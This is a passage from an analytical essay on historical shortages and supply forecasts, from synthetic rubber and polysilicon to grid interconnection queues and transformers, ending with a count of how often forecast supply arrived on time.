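Unlike the shortage Crookes warned of 30 years ahead, the American rubber shortage arrived within months. By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all supplies of natural rubber, according to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*. Although many people had seen the danger, the United States had done little before Pearl Harbor to build a stockpile, grow rubber-bearing plants at home or make synthetic rubber. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo 1958), a study for the Senate, found that in 1939 political and military leaders had apparently given no thought to a synthetic substitute.

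Hucks (1947), an official of the government's rubber agency, recalled that the country needed about 700,000 long tons of rubber a year and had less than a year's supply in stock. In May 1941 the agency had ordered synthetic plants with a capacity of 40,000 tons a year. By the middle of 1942 it had raised the plan to 805,000 tons, including 705,000 tons of GR-S, a general-purpose rubber made from butadiene and styrene. The output figures below come from the Polymer Science Learning Center.

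| Year | GR-S output (tons) | Share of the capacity planned in 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 | 0.5% |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 26% |
| 1944 | 670,268 | 95% |
| 1945 | 756,042 | 107% |

German companies had invented this rubber and were making it in factories before the war, and American companies had made small quantities, so the task in 1942 was to copy a known process on a larger scale. The U.S. government paid for the plants, and American companies ran them and shared patents and technical knowledge that they would normally have kept from one another.

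Officials also had to stop engineers from improving the design. In September 1942, the Rubber Survey Committee, led by the financier Bernard Baruch, recommended that the government make no further substitutions in its plans. Time magazine credited a similar policy that summer with settling the program, and reported in 1943 that 250,000 tons of capacity that predated Baruch's report was about to start production. Where the best method was in doubt, the government paid for more than one, building some plants to make butadiene from petroleum and others to make it from grain alcohol. The alcohol plants were ready sooner and made more than three-quarters of the butadiene for GR-S in 1943.

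Funding achieved much less with guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber. In 1942 Congress provided $45 million for a program based largely on growing it, but the plants take several years to mature, so they could not supply rubber in time.

Synthetic rubber came about two years late under the scoring rule, although few industries have grown so fast. The country needed 700,000 tons of rubber a year, or 2.1 million tons from 1942 to 1944, and GR-S supplied about 41% of that. Stocks, reclaimed rubber and conservation had to cover most of the difference. Baruch's committee proposed nationwide gasoline rationing mainly to save tires by making people drive less.

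### Silicon for solar panels

The substitute for scarce polysilicon was not new. Until the early 2000s, chipmakers bought most of this purified silicon, a fairly steady 20,000 to 25,000 tonnes a year. Solar companies bought almost none in 2000 but nearly half of the world's supply by the middle of the decade, according to pv magazine's *What's next for polysilicon?* The contract price rose from $40 a kilogram in 2004 to more than $200 in 2008.

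Solar cells tolerate more impurities than chips do, and polysilicon producers already knew how to make a cheaper grade with a simplified version of their usual process. According to Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Market Analysis*, they still did not build enough plants because they had lost money expanding for the chip industry and wanted solar companies to commit first. The solar companies saw low spot prices, the prices for immediate delivery, and did not want to finance new plants through large advance payments. Germany then improved its solar subsidy in 2004, and demand rose sharply before either side had acted.

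Several years of very high prices ended the standoff. The spot price of polysilicon peaked at $475 a kilogram in April 2008 and had fallen to $55 by 2010, when many new Chinese plants were under way, according to Bernreuter's *Déjà vu on the polysilicon market* (2024). The research firm iSuppli forecast this fall fairly well. It expected enough silicon for 19.4 GW of panels in 2010, according to PV Tech's *Polysilicon pricing to begin ‘precipitous plunge’ in 2009, says iSuppli report*, and the world installed about 17 GW that year.

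Solar power kept growing during the shortage because panel makers used less silicon per watt and some switched to materials without silicon. The European Commission had set a target of 3 GW of panels in Europe by 2010, and Europe passed it in 2006, when polysilicon was very scarce. The forecast supply of panels therefore arrived, but silicon cost several times what buyers had expected to pay.

The same cycle has since repeated on a much larger scale. After another shortage in the early 2020s, Chinese producers announced so many plants that pv magazine (2024) forecast world capacity of about 4.8 million tonnes in 2026, excluding plants unlikely to be finished, against likely demand of 2.2 to 2.75 million tonnes. In December 2025 the price was $6.88 a kilogram, according to Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Price Trend* (2025).

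### Telephones without operators

A substitute can also exist for decades before a company is ready to use it. Early telephone operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, took so long to replace operators with machines.

Operators became a bottleneck because the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. An area with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible pairs, so large cities had more calls and also needed more operators for each call. By 1930 the American telephone industry employed nearly 190,000 operators, most of them young women. That year a writer named Orbach warned that AT&T would need most of the young women in American cities within a few years if it kept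 growing at the same rate.

Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889, and some small independent telephone companies adopted it. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s produced no real savings. In 1917 AT&T began to recommend automatic switching for large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators. It opened its first dial exchange in 1919. Dial service reached 32% of its network by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but AT&T did not convert its last exchange until 1978.

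The machine was slow to spread partly because AT&T had designed everything else around operators, who also helped lost callers and wrote the billing tickets. Callers asked for a number by giving the name of the exchange and four digits, but a dial had no way to enter a name. AT&T printed letters beside the numbers so that callers could dial the first letters of the name. It also had to replace telephones and directories, rewire exchanges and teach customers to dial.

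Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why such a company might refuse a machine that works. Suppose one activity, such as billing, costs 100 before any savings. Automating either the switching or the billing saves 10, and using the same technology for both, whether manual or automatic, saves 15.

| What the company automates | Cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 − 15 = 85 |
| Switching only | 100 − 10 = 90 |
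| Switching and billing | 100 − 20 − 15 = 65 |

Automating both is by far the cheapest option, but automating only the switching makes the company worse off, so a company that cannot afford to change everything at once is better off keeping its operators. Small towns had another reason to wait, because the machines mainly prevented the rising costs of very large exchanges.

AT&T avoided the shortage by installing machines in the largest cities first and hiring more operators in the meantime. The number of American telephones grew about tenfold between 1902 and 1937, and Orbach's shortage never stopped that growth, so substitution filled the gap in this case too. But AT&T had been testing automatic equipment for more than a decade before 1917, and would have been in serious trouble if it had started only when operators ran short.

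### The cellulosic ethanol mandate

In 2007 the US Congress tried to create a substitute for gasoline by guaranteeing a market for it. It required fuel suppliers to use rising amounts of renewable fuel, reaching 36 billion gallons in 2022 (Congressional Research Service, 2022). Of that, 16 billion gallons was to be cellulosic fuel, made from the fibrous parts of plants, such as corn stalks and wood. Ordinary American ethanol comes from corn grain, whose starch is much easier to turn into sugar and ferment.

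The final requirement for 2022 was 630 million gallons (Biofuels Digest, *U.S. EPA issues 2020-2022 biofuel blending mandates, denies refiners waivers*), about 4% of the original target. Nearly all of it was methane from landfills and farm waste, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began counting as cellulosic fuel in 2014. Production of ethanol from stalks and wood stayed close to zero. Even the reduced targets were too high. The EPA expected 840 million gallons of cellulosic fuel for 2023, but a refiners' association put actual output at about 759 million (EPA 2024). The agency later waived part of the 2024 requirement (EPA 2025).

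The guarantee was weaker than it looked from the headline figure. When the EPA expects output to fall short of the schedule, it must cut the requirement to match. It must also offer fuel suppliers a credit that they can buy instead of the fuel. The credit cost $2.31 a gallon for 2022, according to Biodiesel Magazine's *EPA sets prices for 2021, 2022 cellulosic waiver credits*. Congress set its price so that the credit and gasoline together cost about $3 a gallon before inflation. A refiner therefore had little reason to pay more than that for cellulosic fuel, however scarce it was. In the polysilicon shortage, by contrast, the price rose more than tenfold, which rewarded anybody who could build a plant.

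A producer who could make the fuel for less than that limit would still have had a buyer for every gallon, so the credit explains only part of the failure. The rest of the failure was technical. Cellulose must be treated with heat, chemicals and enzymes before yeast can ferment it, and the raw material arrives in bulky, dirty bales that clog the machinery. Three large plants with a combined design capacity of about 75 million gallons a year opened in Iowa and Kansas in 2014 and 2015, and all three had stopped by 2020. Congress's target would have required about 640 plants of their average size.

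Ethanol also had limited room in the fuel supply. Most American gasoline contained at most 10% ethanol, about 14 billion gallons in all, and producers could already fill nearly all of that with corn ethanol. Most cars could not safely use much more, so the law required purchases of 16 billion gallons without creating enough willing customers for that amount.

American drivers did not run short of fuel, largely because shale drilling raised oil production. But Congress's forecast was for this particular fuel, so it still failed.

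### Cotton during the American Civil War

These cases cannot show whether a shortage causes invention, because people might have invented the substitutes anyway. *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2014) uses a cleaner test from the British cotton industry. In 1860 Britain got 77% of its cotton from the United States and 17% from India. When the American Civil War began in 1861, the Union navy blockaded the southern ports, and India's share of British cotton imports rose to 74% by 1862. The war had nothing to do with progress in textile machinery, so the shortage probably caused any change in invention that followed.

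Indian cotton was dirtier than American cotton, and its small seeds were hard to remove. Three kinds of machine were most important for solving these problems, and Hanlon compared British patents for them with patents for 19 other kinds of cotton-spinning machinery. Before the war, the three kinds received 4% to 6% of the patents. Their share rose above 15% during the war, peaking in 1863, and fell back to 6% by 1867. Patents for these machines roughly tripled relative to the rest. To check whether this could be chance, Hanlon repeated the calculation for each of the 1,540 possible sets of three categories, and almost none showed as large an increase.

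The inventions also seem to have worked. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted about 22% of the Indian cotton they used in 1862 but only 15.5% to 17.9% by 1866–68. The price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton fell early in the war, as expected when a material becomes plentiful. This relative price returned to its pre-war level in 1863, even though India still supplied a much larger share of the cotton than before the war. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but inventors had little reason to adapt machines to cotton from such small suppliers, and its relative price stayed low.

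Hanlon thinks the machines may have improved partly because manufacturers gained practice in making them, not only because inventors pursued a larger market. In either case, the improvements came after the shortage began. Harder problems took longer to solve. Patents for adjustments to existing cleaning machines came within the first year or two, while patents for gins, which remove the seeds and often needed an entirely new design, peaked in 1863 and 1864.

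Mill output still fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of workers lost their jobs or worked short hours. Inventors responded to the shortage within about a year, and they were improving machines for a material British mills already used. But the better machines did not make up for the missing American cotton during the war.

### What the successful substitutes had in common

| Shortage | State of the substitute when the shortage or warning began | Time taken | What it depended on | Verdict |
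|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | Table-top experiments | 15 years to the first ammonia plant, 30 to supply over half the world's nitrogen | A cheap catalyst, a vessel that resisted hydrogen, wartime demand | Held by substitution |
| Telephone operators | In use at small companies | 13 years from AT&T's decision to a third of its network | Changing the whole telephone system | Held by substitution |
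| Rubber | Factories in Germany, small output in the US | 2 years | Government money, shared patents, fixed designs | Late |
| Solar-grade polysilicon | Large factories serving chipmakers | About 5 years | Producers' willingness to build | Held |
| Cellulosic ethanol | Laboratories and small plants | Still missing after 15 years | Cheap processing of dirty, bulky plants | Failed |

In the three cases where the substitute already worked in a factory or a telephone exchange, buyers eventually got what they needed. Synthetic ammonia is the only substitute that succeeded from an earlier stage of development, and Crookes's warning left decades to develop it. When war cut off Chilean nitrate in 1914, the first plant had been running for about a year. If the blockade had come in 1908, when Haber had only a laboratory apparatus, Germany would have had to wait about five years for its first small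 factory.

A working laboratory process was not enough, though. Chemists had made ethanol from wood and straw long before 2007, and the Canadian company Iogen was running a demonstration plant by 2004. The plants that followed had to run for years on real farm waste and compete with gasoline. Synthetic rubber and wartime ammonia faced no such competition because the governments buying them had no adequate alternative and would pay almost any price.

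The easiest substitute did not arrive first, either. Polysilicon producers needed no new technology, yet the shortage lasted about five years because they and their customers each waited for the other to take the risk. The American government took the risk itself and had a harder-to-make product in large-scale production within two years. The gas engines and fuel cells that data centres buy in place of large turbines are in a similar position to polysilicon. They were already on sale when the turbines ran short, and their supply is limited by how many more their makers will commit to building.

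## Whether networks that need permission or a monopoly's consent kept pace

When polysilicon ran short, any company with enough money could build another plant, and eventually many did. A farmer who wanted electricity in 1930, however, usually had only one company to ask. In a network like that, the customer's willingness to pay may matter less than a decision by a monopoly, a regulator or the operator of a connection queue.

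### Electricity for American farms

By 1930 more than four-fifths of American homes outside farms had electricity, but in the mid-1930s only about one farm in ten did. Private utilities saw little profit in the countryside, where a mile of line might serve three customers instead of dozens. Many would extend a line only if the farmers paid for it. In 1935 a committee of utilities told the government that very few farms that seriously needed electricity still lacked it.

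That May, President Roosevelt set up the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) to lend money for rural lines. Its officials expected private utilities to borrow most of the money. When few did, the REA lent to co-operatives, which farmers formed to build and own the lines. The loans ran for about 25 years at around 3% interest. REA engineers also designed lines with fewer poles and standardised construction, which cut the cost per mile from $1,500–$2,000 to under $1,000.

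Suppose three farms share a mile of line. If a utility builds it for $1,800 and needs a 6% annual return over 25 years, each farm must pay about $47 a year for the line alone. If a co-operative builds it for $900 and borrows at 3% over the same period, each farm pays about $17. A farmer who could afford $17 a year but not $47 could be a customer of the co-operative but not of the utility.

About a third of farms had electricity by 1940, nearly half by 1945 and nearly four-fifths by 1950. By 1953, 18 years after the REA began, more than nine in ten did. Private utilities also built faster. Some rushed to run lines through the most profitable parts of a district as soon as farmers there began to organise a co-operative, which suggests those lines would have been profitable earlier. The REA was not the only cause of the growth, because farm incomes also recovered from the Depression in those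 years.

Nobody had forecast when farms would get electricity, so the delay is hard to measure. But farms took until the early 1950s to reach the level of electrification that other homes had reached in 1930, a lag of about twenty years.

### Waiting for a telephone

At the end of the Second World War, about two million Americans were waiting for a telephone. AT&T's factories had spent the war making military equipment. Its local companies were monopolies, but regulators let them earn a return on what they invested, so they had a reason to connect the people on the list. The number of American telephones rose from 28 million in 1945 to 43 million in 1950, when most of the backlog was gone. AT&T also saved equipment by putting several households on one line, which let neighbours listen in on each other's calls. About three-quarters of its home customers had a shared line in 1950.

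For almost forty years, Britain had a waiting list for telephone lines. It ran to several hundred thousand people in the late 1940s and still exceeded a hundred thousand around 1980. The government owned the Post Office, which ran the telephone network, so investment in the network counted as public spending and the Treasury could limit new lines regardless of demand. The Post Office also tried to skip a generation of switches, opening an all-electronic exchange at Highgate Wood in London in 1962. The exchange failed, and the Post Office kept installing switches based on Strowger's 1889 design.

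The government split British Telecom from the Post Office in 1981, licensed a competitor the next year and sold half of the company in November 1984. The waiting list for telephones had largely gone by then, so private ownership cannot have ended it. Higher investment, electronic exchanges and a recession that reduced new orders all helped to shorten it.

### Fibre to the home

In the early 1990s American telephone companies promised to replace the copper wires into homes with fibre or a mixture of fibre and cable. In return, several states relaxed their limits on the companies' profits. Bell Atlantic promised to offer every customer in New Jersey 45 million bits per second by 2010, about 1,600 times the speed of an ordinary modem. Pacific Bell said it would spend $16 billion in California and reach five million homes by the end of 2000.

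Pacific Bell's new owner stopped the project in 1997, and by 2000 hardly any American homes had fibre. The telephone companies had planned to sell films on demand, but trials showed that customers would not pay enough for them. That became a weaker excuse for not building fibre as the web spread. By the end of 2000 Americans had about seven million high-speed lines, most of them from cable companies. Meanwhile, the telephone companies were making good money from the second copper lines that customers bought for their modems.

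This changed mainly because cable companies began to take telephone customers too. In 2003 the federal regulator also decided that telephone companies would not have to share new fibre with rivals. Verizon, formerly Bell Atlantic, started selling fibre service the following year. Fibre was not available to more than half of American homes until the 2020s.

Cable companies were offering around 50 million bits per second in most cities by the early 2010s, so the service itself came about ten years after Pacific Bell's date. New Jersey's regulator reached a settlement with Verizon in 2014 that let it count mobile internet towards its promise.

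### A thousand reactors

In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated American nuclear power, expected about 1,000 reactors by 2000. The country had 104 in 2000, with a combined capacity of about 98 GW. Weak demand explains much of the gap. Total American generating capacity from all sources was about 810 GW that year, less than the commission had expected from reactors alone.

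The forecast as a whole was therefore untested, but the finished reactors show how long permission and construction took. Typical construction time rose from five or six years for reactors that started up in the early 1970s to about twelve for those that started up in the late 1980s. A Department of Energy study of 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 found that they cost about three times the original estimates on average. Utilities had begun building before the designs were complete, and regulators changed the safety rules during construction. Some utilities also deliberately slowed the work once they saw that they would not need the power.

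A finished plant could still lack permission to run. A utility on Long Island completed the Shoreham reactor in the mid-1980s for more than $5 billion. The county refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the plant closed without entering commercial service.

The government later combined the permits to build and to operate into one licence. The first reactors to use it were two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, licensed in 2012 and due in 2016 and 2017. They opened in 2023 and 2024 at more than twice the expected cost. Simpler permission was not enough to keep the project on time and on budget, because the design was new and the builders had little recent experience.

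France did much better. From 1974 its state-owned utility built more than 50 reactors in about 15 years, using a few standard designs, and most took six or seven years to build. Nuclear plants supplied about three-quarters of French electricity by 1990. But the original plan was for roughly 170 reactors by 2000, nearly three times as many as France had that year.

| Case | What held supply back | What ended the delay | How long it took | Verdict |
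|---|---|---|---|---|
| US farm electricity | Utilities that declined to build | Federal loans to co-operatives, cheaper lines | 18 years to reach nine farms in ten | Late |
| US telephones | Factories busy with war work | Peacetime production, shared lines | About 5 years | Late |
| British telephones | Treasury limits on investment | More investment, new exchanges | Almost 40 years | Late |
| Fast home internet in California | Telephone monopolies | Competition from cable | About 10 years past the promised date | Late |
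| US nuclear power | Changing rules, unfinished designs, local opposition | Nothing yet | Still unresolved | Untested because demand fell short |

Rising prices did not end any of these delays. The delay was shortest where the monopoly itself wanted to expand and needed only factory equipment.

### The queue for the grid

Independent companies now plan most new American power plants but need a grid operator's consent to connect them. In the early 2000s regulators worried that utilities would favour their own plants, so they made the operators take requests in order of arrival, forming a waiting list called the interconnection queue. Works in Progress notes that the grid had plenty of spare capacity then, so the arrangement looked simple and fair.

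A power plant goes through the queue in these steps.

1. The developer files a request. Since a 2023 reform by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), it must also pay a larger deposit and control at least 90% of the site.
2. In the system impact study, the grid operator models the flow of power at peak demand with the new plant connected and lists the lines and transformers that would overload.
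3. The developer receives an estimate of what the upgrades will cost and decides whether to go on. Almost 40% of the withdrawals from 2020 to 2023 came at this point.
4. If it stays, engineers work out the physical connection and give a second estimate. The developer then signs an interconnection agreement or leaves.
5. The utility builds the upgrades, and the plant starts up.

When a project withdraws, the studies of every project behind it can become invalid. Suppose three plants apply one after another in the same area, and the first needs a $60 million line that would also have room for the other two. If its developer withdraws because of the cost, the operator has to study the second plant again, and that plant's developer faces the $60 million. Works in Progress describes a 242 MW wind farm that was already running when a restudy raised its bill from $33.5 million to $99 million.

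Most operators now study plants in groups, so the three plants would owe $20 million each, and the first would be less likely to leave. If one left anyway, the other two would owe $30 million each, so the problem is smaller but still there.

#### How long it takes

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory surveys grid connection queues every year. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025) covers requests up to the end of 2024, and the American Public Power Association has summarised the July 2026 edition. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), by Interconnection.fyi, the data company that works with the laboratory, has more recent figures.

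| Year the plant started up | Median wait since the request |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Under 20 months |
| 2008 | 22 months |
| 2015 | 36 months |
| 2023 | 55 months |
| 2024 | 55 months |
| 2025 | 66 months |
| 2026, first half | 58 months |

More than half of the plants in the 2024 figure were in Texas, where the wait is shorter, so the typical wait elsewhere was probably longer than 55 months.

By the end of 2024, developers had withdrawn 72% of the grid connection requests they filed for power plants from 2000 to 2019, or 77% by capacity. In the new edition, which adds requests from 2020, 13% of the capacity was running by the end of 2025 and 75% had been withdrawn. Many of the withdrawn requests were phantoms, so the withdrawal rate overstates how much useful supply the queue has stopped. But more than 40% withdraw after signing an agreement, when developers have already spent a good deal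 of money.

Faster studies would remove only part of the wait. The median time from signing the agreement to starting up was 11 months for plants that opened in 2007 and 35 months for those that opened in 2024, according to Rand and colleagues, who had dates for about a quarter of the operating plants. Developers spend that time securing buyers, permits and finance, and waiting for utilities to finish the upgrades.

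FERC's reforms have begun to show results about three years after their adoption. Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 40 months for those that withdrew in 2024. Weak projects now leave sooner, so the rest face fewer late surprises. The total queue shrank from nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023 to 2,061 GW two years later. California's queue halved in three years, from 363 GW to 182 GW, according to S&P Global (2026).

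Some of that fall is only administrative cleanup. PJM had stopped reviewing new requests in 2022 to work through its backlog. In the spring of 2026 it told developers with old requests to reapply, then removed 353 requests, totaling 43 GW, whose developers had not done so.

PJM (2026) reports that 306 projects in the first group under its reformed queue entered the first round of studies in January 2024, 216 entered the second and 130 the third. The impact studies in the three rounds took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days, about 15 months in all, and projects signed agreements nearly two years after the start. That is faster than the recent national median of more than three years from request to agreement, but many of these projects had already waited for years before the first study began.

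Interconnection.fyi counted 305 GW of gas plants in the queue to connect to the grid in June 2026, 66% more than at the end of 2024. Only 17% of the gas capacity that applied from 2000 to 2019 was running by the end of 2024. At that rate, about 52 GW of the 305 GW would be built, well short of the 84 GW of data centres that SemiAnalysis expects the country to add in 2030 alone. The share could rise because deposits are higher and data centres need the power. Generators that data centres run on their own sites would also add to the supply.

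### Why Texas is faster

Power plants that requested a grid connection since 2010 took an average of about 23 months to reach an agreement with the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, and about 35 months elsewhere. Texas completed 22% of the capacity requested from 2000 to 2019, the highest share of any region, compared with 9% in California and 8% in New York.

ERCOT uses a method called "connect and manage". A new plant can connect without waiting for upgrades to distant parts of the grid, and when a line is overloaded, ERCOT tells some plants to produce less. The developer can start earlier but risks losing sales at busy times.

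Other regions offer something similar, known as energy-only service, but it hardly shortens the wait. Rand and colleagues found that those requests took about 35 months to reach an agreement, against 36 for plants that wanted guaranteed delivery, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Few developers choose it, because most other regional markets pay plants to be available when demand peaks, and a plant without guaranteed delivery cannot collect those payments. Texas pays only for electricity and lets the price go very high in a shortage. FERC does not oversee ERCOT's connection rules, so Texas could adopt this method without federal approval. To match Texas, another region would have to change how it pays power plants as well as how it runs its queue.

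Texas has been much more cautious with large electricity users. ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) explains that new group studies will let them connect only in the places and amounts the grid can support. The governor's audit has also delayed the first group, about 300 projects, until mid-December, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. Grid operators can easily tell a new power plant to produce less, but a new data centre adds to demand on the hottest afternoon unless its owner has agreed to switch off.

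### Connecting large users

Berkeley Lab's survey covers power plants. Nobody publishes comparable national figures on how long large electricity users wait to connect to the grid, though CSIS found waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia. These users go through much the same steps as power plants (inquiry, request, studies, agreement and construction), but often without fixed deadlines. Kahrl and Frick (2026) describe processes ranging from streamlined to ad hoc in *Speed to Power*. When they wrote, only three of the seven regional grid operators had a process for large users.

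The requests are out of proportion to what that process can handle. Kahrl and Frick reported in July that Oncor, a single Texas utility, had more than 180 GW of large users in its queue. After discounting doubtful projects, PJM forecasts that large users will add 39 GW of demand by 2030 to a system with a peak of 154 GW.

The most promising way to shorten the wait resembles connect and manage. A data centre connects before the upgrades are ready and agrees to cut its use when the grid is under strain. A Princeton study found that data centres with their own turbines, solar panels or batteries could in some cases begin operating up to five years sooner, according to Energy Connects' *Flexible Power Accelerates Data-Center Projects, Princeton Says*. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across much of the Great Plains, has designed a temporary service of this kind, in which the user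 accepts interruptions until the upgrades are finished and then becomes an ordinary customer.

Federal regulators have been trying to spread such rules since October 2025, when the Energy Secretary told FERC to speed up connections for users above 20 MW. Climate Solutions Law reports that in January 2026 FERC accepted the Southwest Power Pool's rules for very large users and the power plants built to serve them. In June it ordered the regional operators to justify their existing rules or propose better ones. FERC (2026) suggested that the rules cover new sites with a peak demand of 50 MW or more. The law firm Willkie (2026) notes that FERC issued separate orders instead of a single national rule, an approach that has limited lawsuits in the past.

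PJM, the grid operator, wanted to be able to cut power to large users that had not brought matching new generation. In October FERC, the federal regulator, rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). States regulate sales to final customers and FERC regulates the transmission grid, so a rule about when a data centre may draw power from that grid falls under both jurisdictions.

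Grid operators filed their proposals for connecting large power users with FERC on 16 November 2026. PJM now wants to study new users and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC still has to rule on the filings, 13 months after the Energy Secretary's request. If the rules for large users take as long to work as the 2023 reform for power plants did, the benefits will arrive around 2029.

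### Transformers

A data centre with permission to connect still needs transformers to change the voltage between the grid and the site. Idaho National Laboratory's *Bridging the Gap for Powering Data Centers* (2026) found that developers were building data centres faster than utilities could get large transformers. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that American buyers waited about 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power plant. In 2021 the wait was about a year. Prices had risen by more than 70% since 2019.

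Higher prices do increase the supply of large transformers, but slowly. Manufacturers build them to order, skilled workers wind the coils largely by hand, and the cores need a special steel that few mills make. Hitachi Energy announced a $457 million transformer factory in Virginia in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028.

The queue lengthens the wait for transformers because developers hesitate to order them before signing a connection agreement. A power plant typically needs more than three years to get from request to agreement. If its developer orders the transformer only after signing, another 144 weeks bring the total to about six years, not counting any delay on the site. If the developer orders it at the start, the two waits overlap and the transformer arrives before the agreement. Few developers will risk buying a transformer they may not need when most requests end in withdrawal.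 Utilities could take that risk for them by ordering standard sizes, since an unused transformer could go to the next customer. Kahrl and Frick list such advance buying as a remedy, but a regulated utility would first need its regulator to agree on who pays for the transformers that nobody uses.

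## How often the argument held: the count

Twenty-six of the forecasts and shortages described so far can be judged under the scoring rule. The last column names the premise that decided each verdict: real demand, producers able and willing to expand, a build time that fitted the forecast, or another route.

| Case | Forecast | Verdict | Slip | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US long-distance fibre | Internet traffic doubling every 100 days | Untested | – | Demand: traffic doubled once a year |
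| US electricity for the internet | Half the grid by 2009 | Untested | – | Demand: starting figure about eight times too high |
| US electricity after 1973 | 7% growth a year to 1983 | Untested | – | Demand: grew 2.2% a year |
| US electricity, 1920–70 | Doubling every ten years | Held | None | Build time: short next to 7% growth |
| US military planes | 185,000 in 1942–43 | Late | 6 months | Build time: factories had to convert first |
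| US tanks | 120,000 in 1942–43 | Failed | Never | Producers: short of metal |
| US merchant ships | 18 million tons in 1942–43 | Held | Early | Producers: got the materials |
| US power plants after 1998 | 393 GW of new capacity by 2020 | Held | None | Producers: free to build |
| Solar panels worldwide | 244 GW by 2030 | Held | 14 years early | Build time: new factories within a year |
| Denser chips | 2.2 billion transistors per cm² by 2016 | Held by substitution | None | Another route: repeated exposures |
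| EUV lithography | Available from 2007 | Late | 12 years | Build time: the light source |
| Processor clock speed | 28.8 GHz by 2016 | Failed | Never | Another route: none |
| 450-millimetre wafers | Needed in 2013 | Failed | Never | Producers: unwilling to pay |
| Chips for cars | Minimum needs met by June 2021 | Late | 2 years | Producers: little reason to expand old lines |
| Computer and graphics chips | Easier supply in late 2022 | Untested | – | Demand: sales fell |
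| Nitrogen for wheat | New source needed by 1931 | Held by substitution | None | Another route: synthetic ammonia |
| US telephone operators | Too few within years of 1930 | Held by substitution | None | Another route: automatic switches |
| US synthetic rubber | 700,000 tons a year from 1942 | Late | 2 years | Build time: stocks ran out first |
| Silicon for solar panels | 3 GW of panels in Europe by 2010 | Held | 4 years early | Producers: built once prices soared |
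| US cellulosic ethanol | 16 billion gallons in 2022 | Failed | Never | Another route: too costly to process |
| US farm electricity | None (compared with other homes) | Late | 20 years | Producers: utilities declined |
| US telephones | None (waiting list of 1945) | Late | 5 years | Build time: factories busy with war work |
| British telephones | None (waiting list) | Late | Almost 40 years | Producers: Treasury limits |
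| Fast home internet, California | Five million homes by 2000 | Late | 10 years | Producers: monopolies stopped building |
| US nuclear power | 1,000 reactors by 2000 | Untested | – | Demand: too small |
| French nuclear power | 170 reactors by 2000 | Untested | – | Demand: too small |

Four of these verdicts are new. At the end of 1943, American factories were 52,000 planes short of Roosevelt's two-year target, and building the rest took about six months at the pace of early 1944. Tanks count as failed because factories built less than half the target. Computer chips count as untested because sales were already falling when chips became plentiful. If France had built every reactor it planned, with the same output as those it did build, they would have produced more than twice the electricity the country generated.

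The table leaves out single projects, such as the moon landing and TSMC's first Arizona factory, which met their dates, and the Vogtle reactors, which opened about seven years late. It also leaves out the British cotton shortage and the shipping cycles, which had neither a forecast nor a waiting list to measure a delay against.

### Reached, and reached on time

Demand fell short in six of the 26 cases, so the other 20 tested supply. In 16 of those 20, or 80%, users eventually got the forecast quantity. They got it by the forecast date in only eight, or 40%, and in three of those eight it came through a substitute. The other eight were late by six months to almost 40 years, with a median between seven and eight years.

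Anyone who had relied on all 26 forecasts would have done worse, because in six of the 26 cases the customers never came. The forecast quantity arrived by its date in 8 of the 26, or 31%.

A few debatable verdicts change the rate considerably. American drivers had fuel without cellulosic ethanol, and chip buyers managed without larger wafers, so both cases could count as held by substitution. The EUV delay could be left out of the count, because chip buyers got their denser chips anyway. The on-time rate would then be 10 out of 19, or 53%. Three of the late cases had no forecast, only people waiting. Leaving those out too would make the rate 10 out of 16, or 63%.

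Of the 12 cases that came late or failed, six did so because producers could not expand or chose not to, four because of build time, and two because there was no other route. A forecaster who had allowed generously for construction would still have been wrong about the first six.

### A hand-picked set

These cases are not a random sample. People write about shortages that did damage and forecasts that went badly wrong, and optimists often retell the stories of solar panels and wartime factories, but few people record a shortage that ended on schedule. The cases therefore make a doubtful reference class (a group of comparable past cases used to estimate how a new one will turn out).

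The count understates ordinary successes when it groups several into one row. American electricity has a single row, but the rule that demand doubles every ten years can be tested in each of the five decades from 1920 to 1970. Utilities generated enough to meet the doubling in four of those decades, and in the 1930s the Depression held demand down. Giving each of the four successful decades its own row would raise the on-time rate from 8 out of 20 to 11 out of 23, or 48%.

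| Cases added to the 20 | On time | Reached eventually |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 80% |
| 10 famous failures | 27% | 53% |
| 10 forgotten successes | 60% | 87% |
| 40 forgotten successes | 80% | 93% |

Forgotten successes surely outnumber famous failures, since most goods are on sale most of the time. But few of those successes belong in the count, because the argument matters only where supply has to grow much faster than usual. For the true on-time rate to be 80%, the count would have to be missing two successes of that kind for every case it includes.

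### What happens to large projects

Larger samples do not depend on which stories people remember. The largest belongs to Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why big projects go wrong. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, in strategy+business, reports that it covers more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries and that 91.5% of them ran over budget, over schedule or both. According to a summary of his book for the Next Big Idea Club, nearly 48% finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% also delivered the expected benefits.

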